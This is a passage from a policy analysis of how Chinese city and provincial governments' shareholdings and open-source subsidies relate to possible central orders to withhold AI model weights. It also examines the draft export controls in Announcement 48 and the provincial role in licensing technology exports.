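The shareholdings are worth far more than the subsidies, and the prospectus makes it possible to estimate what a fall in Zhipu's value would cost a city. Suppose that a withholding order reduced the value by a fifth. For any shareholder,

loss = stake × value of the company × 0.2

Beijing city and its Haidian and Daxing districts together held 4.81 per cent of Zhipu after the listing. Zhipu was worth about HK$57.89 billion at the close of its first day of trading, 8 January 2026, according to China Daily (2026). A 20 per cent fall from that value would have reduced the value of their combined stake by about HK$557 million (0.0481 × 57.89 billion × 0.2), or roughly 500 million yuan. That equals 0.08 per cent of Beijing city's general budget revenue in 2024, which was about 637 billion yuan.

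Zhipu's shares then rose sharply, and the company was worth $119 billion when it planned another share sale in mid-2026 (Caproasia, 2026). At that value, the same calculation gives a loss of about $1.14 billion, or 7.8 billion yuan, which is 1.2 per cent of the city's revenue. This estimate is slightly too high for the period after the sale, a July placement on which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advised, because the new shares reduced existing shareholders' percentage stakes.

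| | First trading day | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Zhipu | HK$57.89 billion | $119 billion |
| Value of the Beijing stakes (4.81%) | about 2.5 billion yuan | about 39 billion yuan |
| Loss if the value falls by a fifth | about 0.5 billion yuan | about 7.8 billion yuan |
| Loss as a share of the city's 2024 revenue | 0.08% | 1.2% |

A loss of 7.8 billion yuan would be unpleasant for Beijing city, but it would come mostly out of recent paper gains. The city and two of its districts paid 1.2 billion yuan for these shares, and after the fall they would still own shares worth about 31 billion. The loss would not appear in the general budget because the funds keep separate accounts. Chinese law bars investors who bought before the listing from selling until January 2027.

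The same fall in value would be a heavier burden for smaller governments. It would take about 3 billion yuan off the stake held by Zhuhai, which has less than a tenth of Beijing city's revenue. The districts of Haidian, Daxing and Wuqing also have far smaller budgets than the cities they belong to.

The assumed fall of a fifth is only an illustration. A share price that multiplied by sixteen in about half a year can easily drop by a fifth for other reasons, and officials might not be able to tell how much of a fall an order had caused. An order might not even reduce a lab's value. In its prospectus, Zhipu attributes two of its early jumps in valuation partly to the release of open models, and MiniMax cites its open-source M1 model as one reason for a later jump. But investors might welcome a lab that stopped giving its best product away, if customers then paid for the API. The managers at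 Alibaba who argued against full releases were making much the same bet.

### What a minority shareholder can decide

None of these stakes gives a city control over whether a lab publishes a model, which managers normally decide. Shareholders vote on matters such as directors, changes to the company's articles and new share issues, but the cities have little power in those votes either. Zhipu's founders and the entities they control have agreed to vote together, and they held about 30 per cent after the listing. The local investors in the table held about half as much and have no comparable agreement.

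Before the listing, Zhipu's private investors had special rights, including rights to information, to nominate directors, and to make the company buy back their shares. A city with the buy-back right would have had real influence, because it could have demanded its money back from a lab making heavy losses. But Zhipu's investors gave up that right just before the company first applied to list, and their other special rights ended with the listing.

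A government that supplies the money does not always manage the stake. Pudong's state companies provided 99.8 per cent of the capital in the fund that holds their Zhipu shares, but the general partner is privately controlled. The same is true of the Tianjin fund. District officials can presumably influence these managers informally, because the managers will want to raise public money again. But that influence works only as long as the officials are willing to go against the central government.

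The stakes explain a city's possible motives better than its power over a lab. An official in Zhuhai has no authority over a lab in Beijing, but Zhuhai's shares in Zhipu were worth about $2.2 billion in mid-2026. If an order threatened that value, governments in six cities would have a reason to ask the centre for an exemption, and each could present the request as protecting state assets. They probably would not do so together, because each holds less than 5 per cent, and a city that complained alone would bear all the political risk while the others shared the benefit.

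The centre can also put pressure on Zhipu in ways the cities cannot. In June 2026 the company announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). To list there, a company needs the exchange's approval and must register with the national securities regulator. The city of Shanghai does not decide which companies list. The city shareholders also want the listing to succeed because it would make their shares easier to sell, so they have a financial reason to keep the company on good terms with the centre.

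### DeepSeek and Hangzhou

DeepSeek took no money from any city fund while it was becoming famous. Its parent, High-Flyer, was its only funder until 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside investors for years.

That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. Caixin (2026) found the valuation in a disclosure by a listed luggage maker whose subsidiary had bought a small indirect stake. The Information had earlier reported that the deal had an unusual structure. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, received no voting rights and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the national government's AI investment fund, which invested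 in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights.

Fortune had reported in May that a different national fund, which finances chipmakers, would lead the round. Either way, the state investor was a central government fund. Sacra counts 12 institutional investors, including the national AI fund, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, NetEase and JD.com. A Hangzhou fund could be among those Sacra does not name, in which case it owns part of Liang's partnership and has no vote in DeepSeek.

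DeepSeek soon began talks to raise at least 10 billion yuan in a second deal, at a valuation of 480 billion yuan or more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the talks had been paused, though the company could still go ahead. Sacra cites a Crunchbase report of a much larger round in October, at a valuation of $90 billion. None of these reports identifies a local state investor.

Hangzhou still has much to lose if DeepSeek declines. The company employs well-paid engineers whose taxes go partly to local government, and its presence helps draw other startups and graduates to the city. It also brings prestige that officials elsewhere openly envy. Shareholdings are therefore a poor guide to what a city cares about. Few people in Hangzhou would expect the city to fight harder for Zhipu, a Beijing company in which it had about $2 billion of shares in mid-2026, than for DeepSeek, in which it has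 no known stake.

But Hangzhou would lose less if DeepSeek were ordered to withhold a model than if the city lost the company. DeepSeek would keep its Hangzhou offices, its staff and its API income, so most of the direct financial benefits to the city would continue. Hangzhou would mainly lose the reputation and outside use that come with an open release. The city would also have no formal part in the decision. Liang controls the company, the only outside investor known to have a vote represents the centre, and the two could agree to keep a model's weights private without consulting the city.

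## What local governments gain from open releases

Hangzhou's government can want DeepSeek to prosper without caring whether the lab publishes its weights. A withholding order would hurt this interest only if it made the lab less successful. A city may also value publication itself, for example because its officials have promised to build an open-source industry or enjoy the attention that a free model attracts. It could then oppose an order even if the lab's business did not suffer. These two interests are hard to separate when openness contributes to a lab's success, as Zhipu and MiniMax both told their investors it does.

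### Subsidies for good models and for open ones

Hangzhou offers much larger subsidies for training foundation models than for open-source work. In a draft AI plan of April 2025, the city offered up to 50 million yuan towards the training costs of a foundation model. The developer had to own the core technology, register the model under national rules and have an outside body rate its performance as internationally leading, but did not have to publish anything. For open-source work, the city offered up to 1 million yuan each to at most ten projects a year, which it would pick by downloads, technical rankings and contribution to the open-source community. The final plan kept the 50 million yuan ceiling, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). Shangcheng, one of the city's districts, proposed the same two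 ceilings in its own draft.

The smaller reward does depend on publication, because nobody can download a closed model. Under measures that Hangzhou issued in July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, up to ten companies could receive between 200,000 and 1 million yuan each for models with high downloads and rankings. But the sum is far too small to affect what a leading lab does.

Other cities subsidise the use of models. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for "model vouchers" in its July 2025 measures on AI applications. The vouchers refund up to half the cost when a company uses another firm's model through an API or has it installed on its own machines. In a draft policy, Zhongguancun Science City, a technology zone in Beijing's Haidian district, offered to pay half of companies' API bills, up to 5 million yuan a year. API subsidies probably help a closed lab more than an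 open one, because users of an open model can download it and pay the developer nothing.

### The open-source plans

The cities of Beijing and Shanghai both presented open-source plans on 25 December 2025. Beijing's covers 2026 to 2028. *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用* (Yang, 2025), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists its targets: ten open-source projects with international influence, 30 domestic "star" projects, at least ten of them in AI, and 100 industry-specific models in actual use. The city wants platforms that host open models and allocate computing power, and it encourages them to favour projects that launch there. It will also subsidise purchases of the commercial version of an open-source project that is the first to meet a need in an important industry.

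Shanghai's plan has larger numbers. By 2027 the city wants one or two internationally influential open-source communities, 100 open-source businesses, more than 200 good projects and over 3 million developers. *Shanghai Unveils Plan for China's First Open-Source Platform Targeting Global Users* (Jin, 2025) reports subsidies of up to 20 million yuan for basic software tools. The plan mentions pre-trained models only in a list of things that platforms should offer, along with datasets, tools and applications. The nearest thing to a reward for publishing weights is a yearly selection of projects that launch first on an open-source platform or simultaneously worldwide, and any kind of software can qualify.

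Shanghai's plan allows officials to reduce or waive penalties for minor violations by open-source AI platforms and projects, and the city's cyberspace office is one of the bodies responsible for carrying out this clause. Although publishing a model against a central order would hardly count as minor, the clause commits a local internet regulator to treating open source leniently.

Song compares the two plans as a practitioner in *AI Infra Open Source in China*. In his reading, Beijing city concentrates on infrastructure, such as software for sharing different kinds of chips, while Shanghai wants a large community and users abroad. He warns that targets for "star projects" may lead developers to repackage and hype their work. If he is right, officials could also meet such targets without any frontier models. If Shanghai's three main labs would otherwise have each published two flagship models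 a year in 2026 and 2027, those 12 models would make up 6 per cent of the city's 200 projects, and Shanghai could replace them with ordinary software.

The cities also depend on foundations and code platforms that they don't control. The OpenAtom Foundation, which incubates open-source projects and helps set national standards for them, began in 2020 with backing from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its current chair spent two decades at the ministry, according to the newsletter chinapolicy. The largest Chinese site for sharing models is ModelScope, which Alibaba started with the China Computer Federation, a professional body.

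Hangzhou's programme relates more directly to model weights than either of the December plans. At a conference in November 2025, the city announced its aim to become an "AI Open-source Capital". It offered developers up to 1 million yuan per project and free computing power, and told government bodies and state companies to lead in using open-source technology, according to *Hangzhou urges to build 'AI Open-source Capital'* (2025). In July 2026 it launched an international open-source AI competition with a top prize of 1 million yuan, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Hangzhou launches global AI open-source competition with generous prize pool* (2026).

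Zhejiang's provincial government has promised support for communities that release open models, but its *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not specify an amount. The measures also make influence in open-source communities a criterion for recognising AI specialists, under the Party's provincial Organization Department. That department also manages officials' careers, but the criterion applies only to the specialists. China Electronics News (2026) lists Zhejiang among the places with a dedicated open-source policy but does not name the document, which may be these measures or Hangzhou's package.

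Shanghai gives published models the most direct official recognition, through a call for entries that preceded its larger plan. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于征集本市2025年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知* (2025) let a company enter a model or dataset only if the company had already published it and users had downloaded it at least 10,000 times. The call mentions no prize money.

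| Government | Programme | What it supports | Does it reward publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing city | Plan for 2026–2028 | Star projects, hosting platforms, first commercial uses | Only as one kind of open source |
| Shanghai | Call for entries, July 2025 | Published models and datasets with 10,000 downloads | Yes, with no stated sum |
| Shanghai | Plan of December 2025 | Communities, tools, businesses and projects | Only as one kind of open source |
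| Hangzhou | Measures of July 2024 | Companies whose models have high downloads and rankings | Yes, up to 1 million yuan |
| Hangzhou | Package of November 2025 | Open-source AI projects, free computing | Partly; other AI projects also qualify |
| Zhejiang | Measures of May 2025 | Communities that release open models | Yes, with no stated sum |

These programmes also depend on the centre's approval. Shanghai's plan opens by stating that its purpose is to carry out national arrangements for open source, so city officials could not easily use it to defend a release that the centre had forbidden. But they could point out that the centre had given them conflicting instructions, and central orders tend to lose force when they conflict with each other.

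### Benefits that leave the city

Once DeepSeek publishes a model, a factory in Chengdu can download it as easily as one in Hangzhou. Most of the economic benefit therefore goes to users elsewhere, including foreigners, and Hangzhou collects no tax on it. Economists would call published weights a public good, which a local government tends to undervalue because it counts only the benefits to its own area. The central government is responsible for the whole country, so it has more reason than any city to care about cheap models for Chinese industry. Much of the harm from a withholding order would thus fall on people whom Hangzhou's leaders don't represent.

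Part of the benefit stays in Hangzhou through ModelScope. The platform opened a developer centre in the city in November 2025, with shared laboratories and help for startups. More than 60 developers moved in within weeks, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026). ModelScope held more than 140,000 models at the time, and an order that covered only the strongest ones would leave nearly all of them in place. But the strongest models probably attract far more than their share of visitors, so the platform could lose more than that count suggests.

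### Dragons, visits and conferences

Prestige stays mostly with the city, unlike the economic benefit. In early 2025 Chinese media began to celebrate the "six little dragons" of Hangzhou, young technology companies that had become famous at about the same time. *China's Emerging AI Hub* lists them as DeepSeek, the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, BrainCo (brain–computer interfaces), ManyCore (3D design software) and the games studio Game Science. Only DeepSeek is known for open-weight language models. Game Science became famous for a video game it sells. The city had kept two buildings empty for three years in case the studio needed them.

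Local media have since extended the label. During the annual session of the provincial legislature, Zheng (2026) described 96 "new little dragons" in the provincial newspaper *Zhejiang Daily* and credited the local environment for companies like the original six. Officials can therefore take credit for a successful company whether or not it gives its product away. National leaders have also honoured both kinds of company. The founders of DeepSeek and Unitree attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025.

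Some publicity is about openness itself. *Hangzhou emerges as a hub for open-source AI innovation* (Dou, 2026) praised the developer community around ModelScope. The article appeared in April 2026 in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and the city reprinted it on its website. Zhejiang's governor has promised a "world-class open-source and innovation ecosystem" and named DeepSeek among the province's successes (Hangzhou municipal government, 2026). A city that had built its image on open source would be embarrassed if its best-known lab had to stop publishing. But praise from a central newspaper is valuable because it comes from the centre, and a city would risk losing it by resisting an order from Beijing.

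Shanghai gains prestige by hosting the annual World AI Conference and, since July 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, report that 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement the day before the conference opened. Xi then gave his first keynote in the conference's nine-year history and again endorsed open source. The organization plans to offer developing countries training, computing and data, and open-weight models suit that purpose because those countries can run them themselves.

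If Chinese labs withheld their best models, Shanghai would have less to show its guests. Smaller open models would still suit most of the organization's work, since few of its members have the computing power to run the largest ones. Shanghai also owes much of this prestige to the central government. The foreign minister signed the agreement for China, and Xi's presence made the 2026 conference more important than earlier ones. Shanghai's leaders therefore have a strong reason to follow national policy, however it changes.

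### Does openness help an official's career?

An open release might help a local official by improving the figures superiors use to judge the city, or by bringing the official to national leaders' attention. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors consistently assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation output, and social stability. Openness is not on the list, though a widely downloaded model could count as innovation.

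The figures that officials publicise are similar. In January 2026 Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the city's legislature that Beijing leads the country in registered AI models, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). That count includes closed models, so a withholding order would not lower it. Zhejiang's main target is for its core AI industry to take in 1.2 trillion yuan in revenue in 2030, up from just over 700 billion in 2025. That requires growth of about 11 per cent a year, roughly half the 20 per cent achieved in 2025, so the province could lose a good deal of business to a withholding order and still meet its target.

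No published study appears to have tested whether officials are promoted faster when their cities produce famous open models. Such a study would have very few cases, because the important labs are in three cities, less than two years have passed since R1, and the Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai already sit on the Politburo. Researchers disagree even about whether economic growth helps officials get promoted, and growth is much easier to measure. Open source may well help an official's career, but the evidence for this is limited to what officials say in public and the general importance of patrons.

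### What cities did when labs kept models closed

If cities cared strongly about open releases, some should have objected when local companies kept their best models closed. Alibaba is the clearest test case. On 1 August 2025 Shanghai's government website carried China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), in which a company vice-president said Alibaba had opened Qwen models of every size and type. That September, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Max without its weights. Two months later ModelScope opened its developer centre in Hangzhou, and the city kept promoting itself as a home of open source. Neither Hangzhou nor Zhejiang publicly objected when Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max in November 2026.

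There is no sign that local governments elsewhere have punished labs for keeping models closed either. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and there are no reports of Beijing city withdrawing support over this. Tianjin's Wuqing district invested in Zhipu in December 2024, when the lab's flagship model was still closed. At the 2026 conference, lab leaders told Graylin that Alibaba had closed some models for business reasons and that they had felt no government pressure to close their own.

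This silence is only moderate evidence that cities don't care about openness. A mayor who disliked Alibaba's decision would probably call the company, and outsiders wouldn't hear about it. Alibaba also still publishes smaller models, so Hangzhou has lost only part of what it might want. Qwen4-Max came out less than three weeks ago, too recently for a change in subsidies to show.

A company that chooses to close a model expects to earn more by doing so, and its city can expect a share of the gain. Moonshot has chosen to publish its best models, so an order to withhold weights would force it to abandon a strategy it thinks is profitable. The company would then have a reason to ask Beijing's municipal government for help, and the city could step in to protect a successful local business even if its officials had no interest in open weights.

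## What the centre has ordered so far on open releases

No central body has publicly told Moonshot or any other Chinese lab to keep a model's weights private. The centre has endorsed open source several times, and in October 2026 it proposed an export rule that covers the strongest Chinese models but treats open releases leniently. A few months earlier, officials had privately discussed stricter limits with companies.

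### Support for open source, with a condition

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. In it, the council called for open-source communities and for projects with international influence. Beijing city and Shanghai repeated this aim in their own plans four months later. Cheung and Wang quote another passage, in which the council promises to help countries in the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities. But "opinions" (*yijian*) set a direction and leave the measures to ministries and provinces. These don't require a lab to publish anything, and Alibaba broke no known rule when it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

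Xi's endorsement of "open source and openness" in July 2026 was just as general. Webster traces the phrase to the national AI plan of 2017, whose drafters could not have had language models in mind. Xi's call for security and controllability in the same speech was also routine. He has described development and security as conditions for each other since 2014, and the 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal emphasis. He ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. A local official who cites the speech to defend a release can therefore expect a ministry to cite its passages on security in reply.

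Webster infers from the steady flow of releases that central officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms where people could organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to do so. His inference from the releases is reasonable, but he assumes that central officials assessed each model before its upload, and there is no sign that labs had to report open releases to the commerce ministry before October 2026.

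### The turn towards control in 2026

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, which mainly hears appeals in technical cases such as patent disputes, held a roundtable on open-source AI. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, one participant, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file a notice with the regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers of core technology that bears on national security would in principle not open-source it, or would do so only within strict limits.

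Another participant, Gu Lingyun of Peking University, worried that nobody can take back published weights, but also called them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", because they free Chinese users from foreign suppliers. Outside the roundtable, the scholar Huang Li has proposed a negative list that would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find security flaws in software.

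These were scholars' proposals, and the court does not make export policy. But by late July, according to Cheung and Wang, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the general public.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, describes meetings that the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had already led with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July. Officials from the NDRC, the state planner, also attended. Two of the people said that participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said that officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund AI startups. The officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only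 to future models or never come into force.

Two events help explain the timing. In April, the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had developed its product in China before moving to Singapore. Chinese officials were also deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, to exploit flaws in Chinese software.

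If the meetings produced an informal order to withhold weights, it did not stop the next big release, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, after the Reuters report of 7 July, and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. But Reuters did not name Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, so the release is weak evidence of what officials told the companies it did name.

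### What Announcement 48 would restrict

The ministries used the existing export catalogue, which they have revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export technologies in its prohibited part and need a licence to export those in its restricted part. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) translates the previous revision, which added battery technologies. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Han Kun, describes China's separate regime for dual-use goods and technologies under its Export Control Law. Announcement 48 does not use that regime, but the state could later apply it to models it regards as weapons.

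The commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48 on 16 October (商务部, 2026). They propose adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

The entry that matters most for open-weight labs covers the core technology of large models. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a website's item-by-item reading of the annex, a model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

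- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, by DeepSeek's own figures. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. Labs that are short of computing power often build models in this way, with many parameters in total but few in use at a time. Such a model can pass 2 trillion parameters long before it reaches 10²⁶ operations. The parameter count is also easier for an official to check,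 because it is visible in the file, whereas the compute figure depends largely on what the lab discloses.

The ranking test has no fixed threshold, so a model that needs a licence in October may not need one the following spring, once ten better models exist. Whether a model needs a licence will also depend heavily on which evaluations count as mainstream, since it can come fifth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another.

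The three tests differ from Huang's negative list because none of them measures danger directly. Other entries in the draft are closer to Huang's list. The ministries would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code. They would also prohibit the export of models of any size trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under China's data security law.

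### The tests applied to two current models

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, applied the tests to the models available in mid-October. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it ranked in the global top ten, which would be enough. Labs have since released newer models. How the tests apply is clear for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro but not for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

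| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | Unknown | Probably below |
| 2 trillion parameters | Probably above, like Kimi K3 | Below, at 552 billion |
| Global top ten | Yes; among the top few on Artificial Analysis's index in October | Uncertain |
| Needs a licence under the draft? | Yes | Only if it ranks in the top ten |

V4.1-Flash has just over a quarter of the parameters needed to meet the size test, but it outperforms V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. If independent evaluators found the same, it could enter the top ten and need a licence. The ranking test can therefore cover efficient models, which Chinese labs are known for, even when the two tests of scale would miss them.

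### Why open releases get easy treatment

A model that needs a licence could still reach foreign users through an API, an app or a website, because this would not count as exporting the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also excludes technology that is already public. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models labs have already published fall outside the controls, but a future open release would need a licence, which the lab could get automatically. MOFCOM's spokesperson described the automatic procedure as *ji bao ji chu*, meaning roughly that an export can leave as soon as the company reports it.

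Suppose that a lab has a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants people abroad to use it. The draft would treat its options as follows:

| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through its API | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Licence, granted automatically |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Ordinary licence |

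The lab would thus face a fuller review for giving the model to one foreign bank than for giving it to everyone. This makes little sense as a way of keeping technology in China, but more sense if the ministries mainly want to stop private transfers such as the Manus sale while preserving the open releases that the leadership has praised. An American rule of January 2025 made a similar distinction, requiring licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights. The US government rescinded it before it took effect.

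*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from the state broadcaster CCTV's account 玉渊谭天, gives another reason for leniency. It argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips but testing one for safety takes far fewer, so open weights allow many more institutions, including government bodies, to examine a model for flaws. Because CCTV runs the account, the argument shows how the authorities want people to understand the policy, but it is not an independent assessment.

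For frontier models, the draft is milder than Chen's May proposal. Chen wanted a security assessment before an open release, while the ministries propose a licence that labs would get almost as soon as they filed. The prohibited entries are closer to Chen's top tier, because a company cannot get a licence for a prohibited technology. A lab that had trained a model on core data could not publish its weights.

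It is less clear whether the entry on malicious code could ever apply to a general-purpose model. The strongest models keep getting better at writing attack software, so a broad reading of the entry could bar a lab from publishing its flagship model. The ministries have not suggested such a reading. The question may not be urgent yet, because Webster cites a joint US–UK government analysis which found that recent Chinese models lagged in offensive cyber capabilities.

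### The first registrations

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on MOFCOM's national website before they export any of the listed technologies. This applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, as Manus would have done. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

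The list in the text does not include open releases. The duty probably covers them, because an open-source licence permits people abroad to use the technology, but the reporting requirements are hard to apply. The company has to report the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export, whereas a lab that puts a file on Hugging Face for anyone to take has no single recipient or destination and charges nothing. MOFCOM leaves companies to judge whether they need to register.

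On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered some of its models for both purposes. According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the registration covers recent models and some that MiniMax has yet to release. The ministry therefore already knows about certain open releases before they happen.

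The evidence on DeepSeek is thinner because it comes only from the CCTV-run account, which doesn't name the model. Under the official text, a company that registers gives the ministry information, and the text mentions no waiting period or grounds for refusal. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), another Reuters report, therefore overstates the requirement when it says the two companies won state approval. Officials may have reviewed the models informally, but there is no public sign of it.

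It is unclear whether Moonshot registered its latest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it uploaded after the registration duty took effect. The October reports name only DeepSeek and MiniMax. Moonshot may have registered without publicity, or it may have decided that the duty didn't apply. The ministry has taken no public action against Moonshot.

By early December, about three weeks after the comment period closed on 15 November, the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue. This is not unusual, since they took from January to July 2025 to get from the draft of the previous revision, on batteries, to the final version. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect around the end of April 2027, and the ministries could still change the thresholds or the automatic licence before then.

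### Ministries that want growth and ministries that want control

The public record shows efforts both to defend the industry and to restrain it, but these aims do not divide neatly by ministry. The theory of fragmented authority would predict rival ministries behind a document like this, each pursuing one of the two aims.

| Central body | Steps that help labs grow or share models | Steps that restrict them |
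|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM | Proposed automatic licences for open releases | Led the summer meetings; drew up Announcement 48 with MOST |
| NDRC | Eight-point plan for international AI cooperation, July 2026 | Blocked the Manus sale; attended the summer meetings |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Plan for AI in information and communications, June 2026 | None known on open weights |
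| Securities regulator and Shanghai Stock Exchange | Easier listing for model developers, June 2026 | None known on open weights |

The two bodies most involved in control also promote the industry. MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control issued Announcement 48, while other parts of the ministry exist to increase exports. MOST, which also signed the announcement, has long funded AI research. The June measures from the industry ministry and the securities regulator, listed in the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, support AI companies but do not address publishing weights.

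These policies can work against each other even if no official intends it. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) guideline for large-model companies opens the STAR Market to good developers that do not yet have much revenue. To show that it leads its field, an applicant must discuss how its models ranked over the past year in mainstream evaluations in China and abroad. A place in the global top ten would help with the listing but would also bring the model under export control. While licences are automatic, this conflict has little effect on a lab. If the ministries withdrew automatic licences, a lab that publishes its best models might have to stop because of the same ranking that had helped it raise money.

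Reuters's sources described no argument between ministries at the summer meetings, and the Cyberspace Administration was not among the bodies Reuters named. Any account of where the ministries stand is inference. The industry ministry would plausibly favour open releases, given that it backed the OpenAtom Foundation, and the security services would plausibly oppose some of them.

The best hint of bargaining is the shift between July, when officials discussed limits on open models, and October, when the ministries proposed to license them automatically. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that it and MOST had worked with the ministries responsible for the affected industries and had consulted leading companies, whose objections may have softened the proposal. Xi's speech came between the two dates and could have decided the matter. Or officials may only have been exploring options in July and never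 favoured strict limits. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right, and it contains no mention of a city or province.

### Whether a withholding order exists today

No general order to withhold model weights is in force. The catalogue's restricted entries are still a draft, and even if adopted as written, they would let a lab publish a frontier model after a simple filing. Once the catalogue takes effect, its prohibited entries would require labs to withhold a few kinds of model, such as those trained on core data. No Chinese lab is known to have published a model that the prohibited entries would clearly cover.

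An informal order to a single company is harder to rule out, because neither side would have reason to announce it. Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship closed is consistent with such an order, but equally consistent with its commercial interests. Lab leaders denied any government pressure in July, but that was four months before Qwen4-Max came out, and a company under quiet instructions might also deny it.

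The centre now has much of what it would need to order a lab to withhold weights before they are released. A lab that registers a listed model before uploading it gives MOFCOM advance notice, and an official who objects can call the company while the weights are still private. Once the catalogue is final, the ministry could also stop granting automatic licences and review each open release, without needing a new law.

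For now, the duty to register falls on companies, which do so through a national website. Announcement 48 gives city governments nothing to enforce, and a Hangzhou official who wanted to protect DeepSeek's releases would currently have no order to resist.

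## Provincial offices as licensers of technology exports

Local governments could gain a formal role in open releases once the revised catalogue takes effect. Under rules from 2009, a company applies in its own province for a licence to export restricted technology. A Hangzhou lab would apply to Zhejiang's Department of Commerce, Moonshot and Zhipu to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau, and MiniMax to Shanghai's. No other rule puts a local office so directly between the central government and a release. The Beijing bureau is part of a city government that owns shares in Zhipu.

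### The 2009 Measures

MOFCOM and MOST issued the Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (2009). Article 4 puts provincial commerce departments, together with provincial science departments, in charge of export licences for restricted technologies. They have 30 working days to complete a trade review and a technical review and decide.

The central government delegates this power to the provinces. The Measures rank below the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export. Under those Regulations, the central trade ministry (MOFCOM) receives applications, reviews them and issues licences, while provincial departments act on its authorisation. MOFCOM and MOST could therefore take the power back by rewriting their own Measures. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*,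 a law firm's guide for foreign companies, correctly identifies MOFCOM as the source of the approval authority but doesn't mention the provincial offices that handle applications.

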